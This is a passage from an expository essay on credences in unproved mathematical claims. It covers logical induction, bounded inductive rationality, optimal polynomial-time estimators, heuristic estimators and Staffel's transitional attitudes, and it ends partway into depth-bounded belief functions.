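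Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer can produce such prices. Their algorithm lists every efficient trader and considers each one with a budget of $1, $2, $3 and so on. It scales down any order that could push the trader's total losses above its budget in a plausible world. It then combines all the traders into one firm, multiplying the orders of the kth trader with a budget of b dollars by 2<sup>−(k+b)</sup>. On day n only the first n traders take part, which keeps the calculation finite.

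The algorithm must still find prices at which the firm gains almost nothing. Suppose that for one sentence the firm orders 2(0.3 − p) shares when the price is p, where a negative order means selling. It buys 0.2 of a share at a price of 0.2, sells 0.2 of a share at 0.4, and does not trade at 0.3, so the algorithm can post 0.3. With many sentences, the order for one may depend on the prices of all the others. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem still guarantees a set of prices at which, for each sentence, the firm either places no order, buys at $1 or sells at $0. None of these can make a profit.

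This argument requires orders to change gradually as prices change. A sentence can be true exactly when its own price today is below 0.5. A trader that bought a whole share of it at any price below 0.5 and sold one at any other price would never stop trading, so no price would balance its orders. The rules exclude such sudden switches. A permitted trader might buy a full share below 0.49, nothing at 0.5, and a proportionate amount in between. With a new sentence of this kind every day, the market's prices for them approach 0.5. Such sentences show that no program can have coherent credences over all of arithmetic. The algorithm avoids the contradiction because its prices are not perfectly coherent on any day.

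The algorithm tries one list of fractions after another as prices until the firm's gain for day n is at most 2<sup>−n</sup> dollars in every world. The firm's total gain over all days is then less than $1. After the scaling, its losing traders can lose at most $2 in total, so no single trader can contribute more than $3 to the firm. For the tenth trader on the list with a budget of $5, the multiplier is 2<sup>−15</sup>, which limits its gain before scaling to 3 × 2<sup>15</sup>, or $98,304. Every trader's gain has a limit like this, so no trader exploits the market.

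### What the prices must eventually do

The criterion implies many other properties, including that the price of each sentence must converge over time. If a price kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, making at least 20 cents each time.

The limits of these prices are coherent, provided that the axioms are consistent and the process eventually proves everything that follows from them. The price of every theorem converges to 1, the price of every refutable sentence to 0, and the price of a sentence that the axioms cannot settle to a number strictly between the two. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows that coherent credences that give 1 to everything the axioms prove are never computable, although a formula of arithmetic can define some of them. It also shows that no formula of arithmetic can define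 coherent credences that give 1 to every truth of arithmetic. A logical inductor's daily prices are computable, so they can only approach their coherent limit.

Limiting coherence alone would be a weak guarantee. A program could give a credence of 1 to both "the output is 0" and "the output is 1" until the day the calculation finished, and still be coherent in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore also prove results about the price on day n of the nth claim in a sequence, when any proof of that claim may be far off. An efficient program must be able to write out the sequence, though it need not be able to settle the claims. If each day n is matched with a different remote digit, and the nth claims of ten such sequences state its ten possible values, the sum of the ten prices on day n must approach 1 as n grows. If the sum kept exceeding 1.05, a trader could sell one share of each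 claim, wait for the digit, pay out $1 and keep at least 5 cents.

An earlier and weaker standard, called inductive coherence, makes a similar demand. It has three parts:

1. The credence in a contradiction approaches 0.
2. If each claim in an efficiently generated sequence provably implies the next, the credence in the nth claim on day n settles down.
3. If exactly one of three claims is provably true at each stage of such a sequence, the three credences approach a total of 1.

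These conditions guarantee coherence in the limit, and every logical inductor meets them. They do not imply a credence of 0.1 for a digit of π, because they do not require the agent to learn from frequencies.

The theorem on pseudorandom frequencies applies to a sequence of claims that an efficient program can write out and that the axioms can each settle. In the long run, a share p of the claims must be true, and the same share must be true in every infinite selection that an efficient rule can make, even if the rule uses the market's own prices. The price of the nth claim on day n then approaches p as n grows. Nobody has proved that the digits of π satisfy this condition, so the credence of 0.1 that an uncalculated digit is a seven depends on the assumption that no efficient rule can pick out digits with an unusual share of sevens.

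The theorem on calibration has a further condition. Suppose the market prices the newest claim in such a sequence at about 0.8 infinitely often. If the share of true claims among those priced this way converges, its limit is about 0.8. Otherwise, the share still keeps returning close to 0.8.

The exception matters when many claims depend on the same fact. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a sequence of claims in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The claims in each block are all true if a remote digit of π assigned to that block is even, and all false otherwise. A price of 0.5 is sensible for every claim, but these prices can look badly calibrated. If the block of 1,000 is true, at least 90% of the first 1,111 claims are true. If the next 10,000 are false, at most 10% of the first 11,111 are true. Nobody could have done better without knowing the digits. A stronger version of the frequency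 theorem, which tests only selections spaced widely enough for earlier claims to be settled, still leads to 0.5 here.

### One question with a deadline

Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm would be little help to Savage's bettor, who needs the odds for one digit tonight. They call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses resources inefficiently and has no way to select which questions should get more computation. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, and the known bounds on how long that takes are poor. When they say that prices become accurate "in a timely manner", they mean that the nth claim has roughly the right price on day n from some day onwards, and they place no limit on when that day comes.

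The criterion also allows any price on any one day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor after someone changes its prices on finitely many days. Their example is setting every price to 0 on day 23. If the bettor's deadline falls on that day, the criterion allows a credence of 0, 0.1 or 0.91 that the digit is 7.

She might avoid this problem by using the prices of the specific algorithm that they constructed. But on day n that algorithm considers only the sentences that its first n traders trade in, and it gives every other sentence a price of 0. If none of those traders has traded in sentences about her digit, the prices of "the digit is 7" and "the digit is not 7" are both 0. Later prices depend on the order in which the algorithm lists the traders, which is a matter of choice.

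The order of the list greatly affects the limit on a trader's winnings. If programs are listed from shortest to longest, a trader whose program is 20 binary digits long comes around the millionth place or later, and its limit is a dollar amount with about 300,000 digits. The market may correct its prices much sooner, but the proof does not guarantee that it will.

Slow proofs delay the correction further. If the digit bought on day n is not settled until day 2<sup>n</sup>, the patient buyer of underpriced sevens, starting on day 1, can buy again only on days 2, 4, 16 and 65,536. The digit it buys on day 65,536 will not be settled until a day whose number has almost 20,000 digits. A cleverer trader could hold a hundred unsettled shares at once for $5, but it would still have to wait for most of its results. The theorem applies despite these delays, because it requires only that the trades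 never stop.

She may also be unable to run the algorithm at all. It searches through possible lists of prices, and just 100 sentences priced in whole cents have more than 10<sup>200</sup> such lists. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* describes this search as brute force. A better algorithm could not remove the difficulty entirely. If an efficient program produced the prices, an efficient trader could run the same program. Each day it would find the price of a new sentence of the form "my price today is below 0.5", work out whether the sentence was true, and gain at least 50 cents a share by buying or selling. The market would then not be a logical inductor, so a logical inductor always needs more computing time than the traders it has to withstand.

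An agent with less time could settle for prices that weaker traders cannot beat, such as traders whose running time grows no faster than the square of n. Garrabrant and colleagues expect that this would make the algorithm faster and its prices worse. The bettor would still not know how much time she needs to get a reasonable price on her digit. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) lists the lack of such estimates as a gap in the theory.

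The price need not move to 0 or 1 as soon as the calculation is finished. Once a proof appears, a trader can profit from any remaining error, but only an endless series of profits would violate the criterion, so the price of a proved sentence could stay at 0.5 for a year.

Logical induction gives a reason to prefer 0.1 to 0.91 only as a lasting policy. If the digits are as unpredictable as they seem, a bettor who gave 0.91 to the value 4 for every remote digit would lose to a simple program with no information about any of them. This partly explains why frequencies among computed digits should matter, since a method that ignored them forever could be exploited. But it does not show that her credence about the googolth digit is wrong. The claim that this digit is 4 belongs to many sequences, and the criterion does not determine whether it comes late enough in any of them for the price to be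 right.

### Learning from repeated choices

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) develops a related theory for agents who make choices. An agent might, for example, choose between a certain $0.60 and a payment of $1 if the googolth binary digit of π is 1 and nothing if it is 0. Under Bayesian decision theory, the agent should compute the digit. But if the agent cannot predict the digit in the time available, taking the 60 cents seems rational, and the paper's theory is meant to explain why.

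It does so by having the agent face an endless series of choices. Each time, the agent picks an option, estimates its reward and then receives the actual reward. The agent also has a list of hypotheses, each of which is a program that recommends an option and promises a certain reward. Two conditions make the agent what Oesterheld and colleagues call a boundedly rational inductive agent:

1. Its estimates do not exceed its rewards on average in the long run.
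2. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must test it by following its recommendations. It may keep rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose the agent is repeatedly offered a choice between 40 cents and a bet that pays $1 if a remote binary digit of π is 1, with a different digit each time, and always takes the 40 cents. One hypothesis recommends the bet and promises 49 cents. If the digits behave like fair coin tosses, and the agent's choice of when to test is unrelated to them, 1,000 tests will bring in about $500 against promises of $490. The agent then has no reason to reject the hypothesis and must raise its estimate of what it will receive to at least 49 cents. It may not overestimate forever, so it has to start taking the bet. A hypothesis that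 promised 60 cents would fall about $100 short over the same tests, so the agent could keep rejecting it. With hypotheses that promise amounts ever closer to 50 cents, the agent learns to take the bet when the certain payment is below 50 cents and refuse it when the payment is above.

An auction can produce such an agent. In each round the hypotheses bid for control, and none can bid more than it has in its account. The winner pays the reward it promised and receives the actual reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much runs out of money. Every account also receives small allowances, which shrink from round to round but add up to an unlimited amount, so no hypothesis is permanently shut out. The auction does not have to find prices that balance everyone's orders. If the hypotheses run within a certain time limit, the agent needs more time than that only by a factor that can grow as slowly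 as one likes. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that, apart from trivial cases, no such agent can run within the hypotheses' own limit.

The theory's computing time grows much more slowly than that of logical induction, but the theory gives up much of what made logical induction attractive as an account of credence. The agent estimates the rewards of the options it chooses instead of giving a credence to every sentence. The paper leaves open whether a modified version could also guarantee coherence.

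The guarantees still concern the long run. Oesterheld and colleagues say that if remote binary digits of π are unpredictable, a rational agent must eventually bet on them at even odds, but "need not bet 50-50 'out-of-the-box'". They conclude that a theory giving practical odds on a single question, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, "cannot exist".

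A fully general method seems out of reach, since even a program that only forecasts coin tosses does badly on a sequence built to defeat it. But such sequences do not rule out a reason to prefer a credence of 0.1 to one of 0.91 for the googolth digit of π, because nobody chose that digit with the bettor's method in mind. A theory limited to ordinary questions like this one would need to define "ordinary", and neither logical induction nor bounded inductive rationality includes such a definition.

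## Credences as the best forecast an efficient algorithm can make

No forecaster can do well on a sequence built to defeat her, but she may never face one. If she can say how often each question is likely to come up, she can compare methods by their average penalty over those questions. On this approach, a credence is right for a bounded agent if it comes from an efficient method and no other efficient method does noticeably better on average over a class of similar questions.

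### Bits that no efficient method can predict

The approach works best in cryptography, for pseudorandom generators like the one behind Gaifman's coin, which stretch a short random seed into a long sequence of binary digits (bits). In the early 1980s, the computer scientists Manuel Blum and Silvio Micali built one from remainders. A toy version starts with a secret number from 1 to 22, say 3. Raising 5 to that power and dividing by 23 leaves a remainder of 10, which becomes the next power, and so on. The remainders are 10, 9, 11, 22, 1, 5, 20, 12 and so forth. Each remainder up to 11 gives a 1 and each larger one gives a 0, so the output begins 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0.

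Anyone can predict this sequence by trying all 22 secret numbers. If we replace 23 with a prime several hundred digits long, each step forward is still quick, but nobody knows an efficient way for an ordinary computer to work back from a remainder to the power that produced it. Blum and Micali proved that any efficient program that predicted the next bit noticeably better than chance could be used to do this efficiently.

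To define "noticeably", suppose that the seed has n bits and that a program sees the start of the output and guesses the next bit. The generator passes the next-bit test if, for every efficient program and every fixed power c,

$$\Pr(\text{the guess is right}) < \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{n^c}$$

once n is large enough. The probability is taken over random seeds.

Andrew Yao proved at about the same time that a generator passes this test exactly when no efficient program can tell its output from real coin tosses, a property called computational indistinguishability. Suppose a program answers "yes" 10 percentage points more often on 1,000 bits from the generator than on 1,000 coin tosses. If we replace the coin tosses with the generator's bits one at a time, at least one replacement must raise the rate of "yes" answers by 0.01 percentage points or more. We can use that increase to guess the generator's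 next bit at that position correctly at least 50.01% of the time.

All this assumes that pseudorandom generators exist, which nobody has proved. They exist if and only if one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but that no efficient program can reverse except in rare cases. A proof that one-way functions exist would also settle whether P equals NP, that is, whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. A large quantum computer could break Blum and Micali's generator by recovering the powers efficiently.

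An argument in Kosoy's *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (2016) extends the next-bit test from guesses to credences. Giving every bit a credence of 1/2 results in a squared penalty of 0.25 each time. Suppose some efficient program had an average penalty of 0.24. We could use it to guess the bits, guessing 1 with a probability equal to its credence. The chance of a wrong guess is then the distance between the credence and the actual bit, which averages at most the square root of 0.24, or about 0.49. The guesses would be right at least 51% of the time, so the generator would fail the next-bit test.

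Even when the output seen so far determines the seed, 1/2 remains the best efficient forecast of the next bit. No efficient statistic can noticeably improve on it, because one that did would break the generator.

No comparable result covers the digits of π. We could form a class of questions by picking random positions among the first 10^100 digits and asking whether the digit at each is a 7. The best forecast an efficient algorithm can make may well be 0.1, but nobody has derived this from the hardness of a standard problem.

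### The lowest average penalty

Kosoy's theory extends the standard to questions whose best forecast is not 1/2. In Kosoy's opening example, a car passes with the number plate 7614829, and a friend with no special gift for arithmetic bets that the number is composite, offering odds of 10 to 1. About 6.3% of numbers near this size are prime. This one is odd and not divisible by 3 or 5, which raises the chance to about 24% (Kosoy rounds more coarsely and gets 22%). Accepting the bet is worthwhile at those odds, although it loses because 7614829 is 271 times 28,099.

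In the formal theory, a class of questions has a probability distribution for each size k, such as one that gives equal weight to every k-digit number. Let f(x) be 1 if the answer to question x is yes and 0 if it is no, and let P(x) be the credence that an efficient program gives to yes. Kosoy calls P an optimal polynomial-time estimator if, for every other efficient program Q,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(P(x)-f(x))^2\big] \le \mathbb{E}\big[(Q(x)-f(x))^2\big] + \varepsilon(k).$$

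Here 𝔼 is the average over questions of size k, and ε(k) is an allowance that shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of k. The theory also covers other kinds of allowance.

Optimal estimators are well calibrated, under some technical conditions. Suppose an estimator gave some claims credences between 0.7 and 0.8, and only 60% of them were true. A rival algorithm could give the same credences but lower each of these by 0.1, which would reduce the average penalty on those claims by at least 0.01. An optimal estimator therefore cannot make this mistake on a large share of the claims. If a share α of the claims receive credences between a and b, the proportion of them that are true lies between a and b to within a margin of √(ε/α), for some small allowance ε. If the allowance is one in a million and the share is 1%, the margin is one percentage point. If only one claim in a million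 falls in the range, the margin is 1, which allows any proportion to be true.

Several other rules of probability also hold approximately. If two answers exclude each other, the sum of their best forecasts is a best forecast that one or the other is right. Dividing the forecast for "A and B" by the forecast for B gives a best forecast for A among the questions where B is true, provided these are not too rare. Kosoy describes a kind of independence, in which learning one answer does not help an efficient program with the other, and proves that the two forecasts can then be multiplied to forecast that both are right. The match with logic is looser than in ordinary probability, because these rules allow a small average error and a forecast of exactly 1 does not guarantee that the answer is yes.

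The conditional forecasts also avoid the problem that a false mathematical statement implies every other statement. Suppose a secret key begins with 0, but no efficient program can discover this from the scrambled text. A codebreaker may still ask how likely the second bit is to be 1 if the first is 1. In Kosoy's theory, the best forecasts over the whole class of messages determine the answer to within a small average difference.

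### Classes without a best forecast

Some classes have no optimal estimator. Suppose the only question of size k is whether the digit of π at position 10<sup>k</sup> is a 7. A program that always gives a credence of 1 has no penalty at sizes where the answer is yes, and a program that always gives 0 has none at the other sizes. Both programs are efficient, so an optimal estimator would have to do almost as well as each of them at every size, which would require credences close to the correct 0 or 1 nearly every time. If no efficient program can compute these digits, the class has no optimal estimator. The definition works better when each size has many questions, such as one for every k-digit position, because a program that always gives 1 is then right only about a tenth of the time. Logical induction can give 0.1 even for the sequence with one digit per size, if the digits look random enough,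 because a trader has to profit over many sizes.

Kosoy also proves that every class has an optimal estimator if programs may use advice, a short string prepared in advance for each size. The advice can be the best program of the permitted length, but finding that program may take a great deal of computation, and for some classes no computer could find it.

The more useful result applies when someone can efficiently produce random questions together with answers that are right on average. For example, we can choose two random 200-digit primes, multiply them, and ask for the last digit of the smaller one. We know the answer because we chose the primes, but someone who sees only the product may be unable to find it. Kosoy's estimator produces many practice questions, runs every sufficiently short program on them, and answers the real question with the program that had the lowest total penalty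 in practice. It needs no advice unless the method of producing questions does.

Both results guarantee less than the definition above requires. The excess penalty has to be small only on a weighted average over all possible time limits. It may still be large at a particular deadline, so Savage's bettor could not learn from these results how good her forecast is tonight.

### Fair bets and what remains subjective

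MacFie reaches a similar standard by starting from fair bets. A method is a function that sets a price, and so a credence, for every statement in a class. MacFie looks for the function with the best average score within a fixed limit on computation. The best function can change as more computing power becomes available, and this change is a counterpart to learning from evidence.

Judging a method by its worst result would not work. A method that always came out on the right side of 1/2 would solve the problem exactly. Any other method has a worst squared penalty of at least 1/4, and giving 1/2 to everything achieves exactly that. The forecaster also can't let an opponent choose the bets. MacFie cites a result by Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma on whether logical formulas can be made true, which implies that if P does not equal NP, efficient buyers can gain more than some fixed amount, infinitely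 often, against any efficient list of prices. MacFie's forecaster therefore bets "against nature", on questions that come up in practice.

MacFie finds several sources of subjectivity in this model. A statement might have neither a proof nor a refutation, in which case nobody could settle the bet. There might be no unique best function, and somebody has to decide which class a question belongs to. We also cannot use the model to judge a credence in a single question, because the best program for one question just prints the right answer. MacFie concludes that assessing general methods makes more sense, since people tend to use the same rules of thumb across many problems.

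Non-uniqueness is a smaller problem than it seems, because Kosoy proves that two optimal estimators for the same class differ little on average. For example, if their average squared difference is one in a million, they can differ by 0.5 or more on at most one question in 250,000. The dependence on the choice of class is harder to remove.

### Presuming independence

MacFie discusses an example from the logician Kurt Gödel, the claim that for each n there is a digit other than 0 between the nth and n²th digits of π. Gödel said that the claim's probability approaches 1 as people check more values of n. George Boolos, another logician, wondered whether it made sense to ask when the probability would pass 0.999. The question makes sense if we treat the digits as independent random draws. For n = 3, the claim fails only if five digits in a row are 0, which has a chance of one in 100,000, and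 the chances for all larger n add almost nothing. The credence therefore passes 0.999 once someone has checked n = 2.

This calculation does not use a record of similar claims. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, ask how to make such reasoning precise. Their starting point is a rule that mathematicians already use informally. If we have estimates for the probabilities of A and B and know nothing about how they are related, we estimate

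$$\Pr(A \text{ and } B) \approx \Pr(A)\Pr(B),$$

and revise the estimate if somebody finds a connection.

Their main example is pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. By the prime number theorem, if x and x + 2 were prime independently of each other, the chance that both are prime would be about 1/(ln x)². Adding these chances for all x up to a million gives about 6,250 pairs.

But x and x + 2 are either both odd or both even, so they are both odd half the time, compared with a quarter of the time for two unrelated numbers. This doubles the estimate. The chance that 3 divides neither of two unrelated numbers is 4/9, but it divides neither x nor x + 2 only when x leaves a remainder of 2 on division by 3, which has a chance of 1/3. This multiplies the estimate by 3/4. Larger primes make smaller corrections of the same kind.

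| Connections taken into account | Estimated pairs below one million |
|---|---|
| None | 6,250 |
| Divisibility by 2 | 12,490 |
| By 2 and 3 | 9,370 |
| By 2, 3 and 5 | 8,780 |
| By 2, 3, 5 and 7 | 8,540 |
| By every prime | 8,250 |
| Actual number of pairs | 8,169 |

The final estimate is within 1% of the truth, but the correction for 2 on its own made it worse. Christiano and colleagues expect this to happen even with an ideal method, since a valid argument can by chance move an estimate away from the truth.

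Applied to x and x + 1, the same reasoning predicts about 6,250 pairs of primes below a million and infinitely many in all. But one of the two numbers is always even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. Once somebody notices this, the credence in "there are infinitely many such pairs" drops from 1 to 0. Christiano and colleagues say that their probabilities cover only the uncertainty due to chance, not the possibility of an overlooked connection. They do not require the estimates to be calibrated, so a bettor who used them directly as her odds would be taking an extra risk.

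The goal is a heuristic estimator, an efficient program that takes a statement or quantity, together with a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess. It should meet six conditions:

1. It estimates a known constant correctly.
2. Its estimate for a sum is the sum of its estimates for the parts, and multiplying a quantity by a constant multiplies the estimate by the same constant.
3. If someone supplies a proof that a quantity is at least 0, the estimate is at least 0.
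4. Irrelevant arguments do not change the estimate.
5. Neither does repeating or reordering the arguments.
6. If no argument connects two quantities, the estimate for their product is the product of the two estimates.

Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that meets all six. The simplest candidate treats the steps of a calculation as independent. In their example with three input bits, it estimates that the output is 1 for 47% of inputs, but the true figure is 25%. The estimate is wrong because two intermediate steps share an input, so they are not independent.

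An estimator of this kind could address single questions that have no obvious class. One example is whether any 256-bit input to SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles data into 256 bits, produces an output of all zeros. If the outputs behave like independent coin tosses, each of the 2<sup>256</sup> inputs has a chance of 2<sup>−256</sup>, and the chance that at least one works is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%. Christiano and colleagues estimated from a sample that they could find a convincing argument of this type for more than three quarters of the conjectures on Wikipedia's list of 105 unsolved problems in number theory, though they warn against taking the figure too seriously. They note that a logical inductor would not raise its probability for a conjecture just because such an argument exists, since it would first have to learn from experience that arguments of this type predict well.

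Later work has further refined the conditions. Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) studies estimates for circuits, which are networks of simple logical operations, and focuses on the conditions about sums and proofs. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If a bettor expects studying one more argument to raise her estimate from 0.3 to 0.4 on average, she already has a reason to raise it.

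### One number in many classes

Like the 121-digit prime that Rabin and Pratt found, the number plate 7614829 belongs to many classes that suggest different credences: 6.3% for all numbers near its size, 12.6% for the odd ones and 9.5% for those not divisible by 3. Insurers have a similar difficulty with a customer who both smokes and runs marathons, and they commonly use the narrowest group with enough data. This fails in mathematics because the narrowest class containing 7614829 contains only that number, and the share of primes in it is 0. A workable rule therefore has to stop narrowing the class before the class settles whether the number is prime.

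In Kosoy's theory, the limit on computation determines how finely to divide the numbers into classes. A program that gives 6.3% to every number of this size is not optimal, since another efficient program can do better by checking the last digit. An optimal estimator already uses every distinction that an efficient program could exploit, and Kosoy proves that it stays optimal on any smaller class that an efficient program can identify. We therefore don't have to choose between the class of odd numbers and the class of numbers not divisible by 3, because the same estimator is optimal on both.

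The guarantee weakens as the class gets smaller, because the allowance for error is divided by the class's share of the questions. The allowance doubles for the odd numbers. For a single one of the nine million seven-digit numbers, it is multiplied by nine million, which leaves no useful guarantee. The result also depends on what counts as efficient. Polynomial-time programs can test whether a number is prime, so if all such programs are allowed, the best forecast for the number plate is 0. Kosoy notes that the example needs a stricter limit, such as allowing only programs that finish very quickly when many processors share the work.

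Sometimes an agent knows the frequency in each of two classes but not in their overlap. Christiano and colleagues discuss a case like this, in which two good arguments about round trips through a network lead to different estimates, and they combine them by presuming independence again. For primes, if r is the share among all numbers and r₁ and r₂ are the shares in the two classes, the same step gives r₁r₂/r. The odd numbers and the numbers that 3 does not divide give

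$$\frac{12.6\% \times 9.5\%}{6.3\%} \approx 19\%,$$

which is correct, because whether a number is odd is unrelated to whether 3 divides it. Other classes may have a hidden connection. For some kinds of network, the combined estimate was much worse than the crudest one until Christiano and colleagues corrected for a connection they had overlooked.

How a question arose can also help us choose the class. In Kosoy's story, the bet is attractive because the friend is bad at mental arithmetic and has probably never seen the car before. If the friend were a mathematician who had already factored the number, the relevant class would be the numbers on which she offers such bets, and few of those would be prime. The bettor can use ordinary evidence about her friend to decide between the two classes.

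This does not work as well for the googolth digit of π, which philosophers picked because it is easy to describe. But the choice between classes matters only if they lead to different credences, and the computed digits of π, e and the square root of 2 all suggest 0.1. Giving 0.91 to the value 4 would require a class in which 91% of the digits are fours. An efficient program would have to recognise the members of that class, and nobody could have chosen them by looking up the digits first. No such class is known. This is a reason to prefer 0.1 even for this one digit, though a weaker reason than the one for giving 1/2 to a pseudorandom bit.

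For Goldbach's conjecture, the plausible classes may well give different odds. We could compare it with other conjectures in number theory, with claims that have survived a huge number of checks, or with problems that have been open for more than 280 years. Nobody can generate random conjectures of these kinds along with their answers, so we can't use Kosoy's method of practice questions. Two mathematicians who chose different classes could disagree about the odds, and neither could show that the other had used a worse method.

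## The view that an unfinished calculation earns only a provisional attitude or a range

Three positions, each with defenders, reject the assumption that an agent must choose between certainty and a settled intermediate credence. One mathematician might treat her credence in Goldbach's conjecture as a working figure that she will discard once she has thought further. Another might give only a range, such as 0.7 to 0.99. A third might doubt that any figure for such a question is fit to act on.

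### Credences held while the reasoning continues

Julia Staffel's *Credences and Suspended Judgments as Transitional Attitudes* (2019) describes Una, a beginner in logic who has to say whether a formula is a tautology. When she first reads the formula, her credence that it is a tautology is 0.5. She then writes out a truth table, which checks every combination of true and false for the formula's parts, and her credence rises to 0.8. Because she doesn't fully trust her table, she also constructs a proof, which makes her almost certain.

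Staffel calls the credences of 0.5 and 0.8 transitional attitudes and the final near-certainty a terminal attitude. Someone reaches a terminal attitude when she concludes her reasoning about what her evidence supports. She takes a transitional attitude towards a possible answer before then, while she still regards the question as open.

An intermediate credence can be either terminal or transitional. A detective who has reviewed all her evidence and found it inconclusive may end with a terminal credence of 0.5, even if she plans to look for more evidence tomorrow. A question can also be open for someone who does not intend to answer it. Staffel's example is her own credence that 997 is the largest prime below 1,000, which she counts as transitional although she was not trying to find out. By the same reasoning, a bettor's credence of 0.1 in each possible value of a remote digit of π can be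 transitional even if she never starts the calculation.

People normally keep a conclusion until they learn something new or suspect a mistake, and they use it to revise their other opinions. A transitional credence only reflects how the reasoning has gone so far. Someone halfway through a hard problem may prefer saying "I can't tell yet" to reporting a transitional credence.

A conclusion can also become provisional again. In *Transitional Attitudes and the Unmooring View of Higher-Order Evidence*, Staffel discusses two friends, Claire and Mallory, who split a restaurant bill and add a 20% tip. Claire correctly works out that each owes $25, but Mallory gets $27. Once they compare answers, neither can reasonably treat the question as closed. The bill still implies $25, so a lower credence in that answer cannot be the right conclusion to draw from it. Staffel proposes that Claire may hold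 the lower credence as a transitional attitude while she redoes the sum.

### A separate standard for each

On the usual theories, Una had conclusive reason to be certain of her tautology before she wrote anything down. Staffel accepts this as an account of what her evidence supports. But becoming certain after one unchecked truth table would have been rash, and the usual theories cannot explain why a credence of 0.8 was more reasonable.

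In *Suspension in Inquiry* (2024), Staffel proposes a different standard for transitional attitudes, which she calls pro tem rationality. An attitude meets it under two conditions:

1. The person adopts it while using a permissible method of settling the question.
2. It is suitably attuned to the evidence she has considered so far and to how she has considered it.

The first condition excludes a detective who consults only horoscopes. The second allows the rational credence to change as the work proceeds, even though the evidence stays the same.

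Staffel's *Unfinished Business* (2025) pairs pro tem rationality with pro toto rationality and has a chapter on modelling logical learning called "Bayesian Double Standards". The chapter's title fits the 2019 paper's point that neither the probability axioms nor conditionalization takes account of how far someone's reasoning has got. Having two standards allows the axioms to apply only to Una's final credence. Her earlier credences then need a separate model, which Hacking's axioms or Skipper and Bjerring's limited steps of reasoning could provide.

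The definition of pro tem rationality gives no reason why Una's credence after the table should be 0.8 instead of 0.7. Staffel allows for a range of rational credences at a given stage. If beginners' tables give the right answer about four times in five, one could defend 0.8 on that basis, but this is an argument from calibration. The distinction between transitional and terminal attitudes explains why an intermediate credence can be rational, but another theory is needed to determine how high it should be.

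### Suspending judgement while still inquiring

The philosopher Jane Friedman holds that someone who is still inquiring into a question should suspend judgement on it, and that it is incoherent to inquire while believing an answer. Suspending judgement in this sense is compatible with having a credence. A bettor can suspend judgement about which digit is correct and still assign each digit a credence of 0.1.

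Matthew McGrath uses "suspending judgement" more narrowly, to mean putting off judging until later, which practical considerations can justify. He distinguishes this from being agnostic, which means having an intermediate degree of confidence and can be justified only by evidence and a person's grasp of it. A detective who expects decisive DNA results tomorrow may be agnostic because her present evidence is inconclusive, and also suspend judgement because better evidence is on its way.

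Staffel changes the example so that the detective's present evidence already points to the gardener. The detective could see this with another couple of hours' thought, but she sensibly decides to wait for the laboratory. Her agnosticism tonight still seems reasonable. McGrath's distinction explains why she may put off judging, but not why she may have a middling credence that the gardener did it, since her total evidence supports a high one. Pro tem rationality explains why the middling credence is permissible, because she has not yet seen that her evidence points to the gardener.

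Staffel argues that a simpler explanation, on which reasoning produces new evidence, leads to a regress. That explanation would make tonight's evidence inconclusive, so one standard would be enough. The regress arises if a justified belief requires the detective to see that her total evidence supports it, and whatever she sees in this way becomes part of her evidence. Seeing the support then enlarges her evidence, so she must see that the enlarged evidence supports the belief too, which enlarges it again, and so on without end.

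Brian Weatherson stops the regress by requiring extra evidence only for steps that are not obvious. Staffel replies that the detective may need no intermediate steps, because the gardener's guilt may become obvious once she thinks of two facts at the same time. This reply works for the detective, but it is weaker for a remote digit of π, which takes an enormous number of intermediate results to calculate. For long calculations, Weatherson's view may need only one standard to achieve what Staffel's view achieves with two.

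### When time runs out

In another version of the example, Una's test ends just after she has finished her truth table, and she quickly writes "tautology". Staffel thinks that Una's credence of 0.8 is still not her conclusion, even though she has acted on it. Someone reaches a conclusion when she completes the procedure she was using to evaluate her evidence, and Una's procedure included a proof that she had no time to write. She may well go home and finish it. Staffel thinks that people are generally reluctant to act on transitional credences, but that a deadline, an interruption or a problem they cannot solve may force them to.

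A less careful student who never meant to check her table would be finished at the same point, so if she also had a credence of 0.8, it would be terminal. Although both students have written the same table and the same answer, Una's credence is rational for the stage she has reached, while her classmate's falls short of the certainty that the axioms require of a conclusion. This difference in standards seems fair if the classmate was lazy, but less fair if checking was not worth the effort.

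The same difficulty arises for Savage's bettor. Suppose she plans only to look up how often each digit has occurred so far, settle on a credence of 0.1, and stop. If that completes her procedure, her credence is terminal and falls short, although she was right not to do the calculation. Staffel could reply that the question is still open for the bettor, as the question about 997 was for Staffel, and that the bettor has only decided how to bet. But then whether a credence is terminal depends on more than whether the planned reasoning is complete.

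Another reply starts from a view Staffel calls plausible, that evidence supports a claim for someone only if she can see the connection. Nobody can work out the googolth digit, so on this view a credence of 0.1 might be a rational conclusion about it. This would help the bettor, but it would also make a second standard unnecessary in her case. The view also conflicts with the probability axioms, which apply regardless of a person's abilities.

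Whether her credence is provisional or settled makes no difference to the odds she should accept tonight.

### Ranges that narrow as the reasoning goes deeper

A single number also doesn't show how much information it is based on. The economist David Schmeidler complained that two symmetrical possibilities each get a probability of one half whether we have a little information about them or a lot. *Depth-bounded Belief functions* (Baldi and Hosni, 2020) replaces the number with a lower and an upper bound, which depend on what the agent knows and how much reasoning she can do.

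The agent starts by dividing a total weight of 1 among the pieces of information that she might have, including none at all. Let m(E) be the weight of a piece of information E. At depth k, the lower bound for a claim A is

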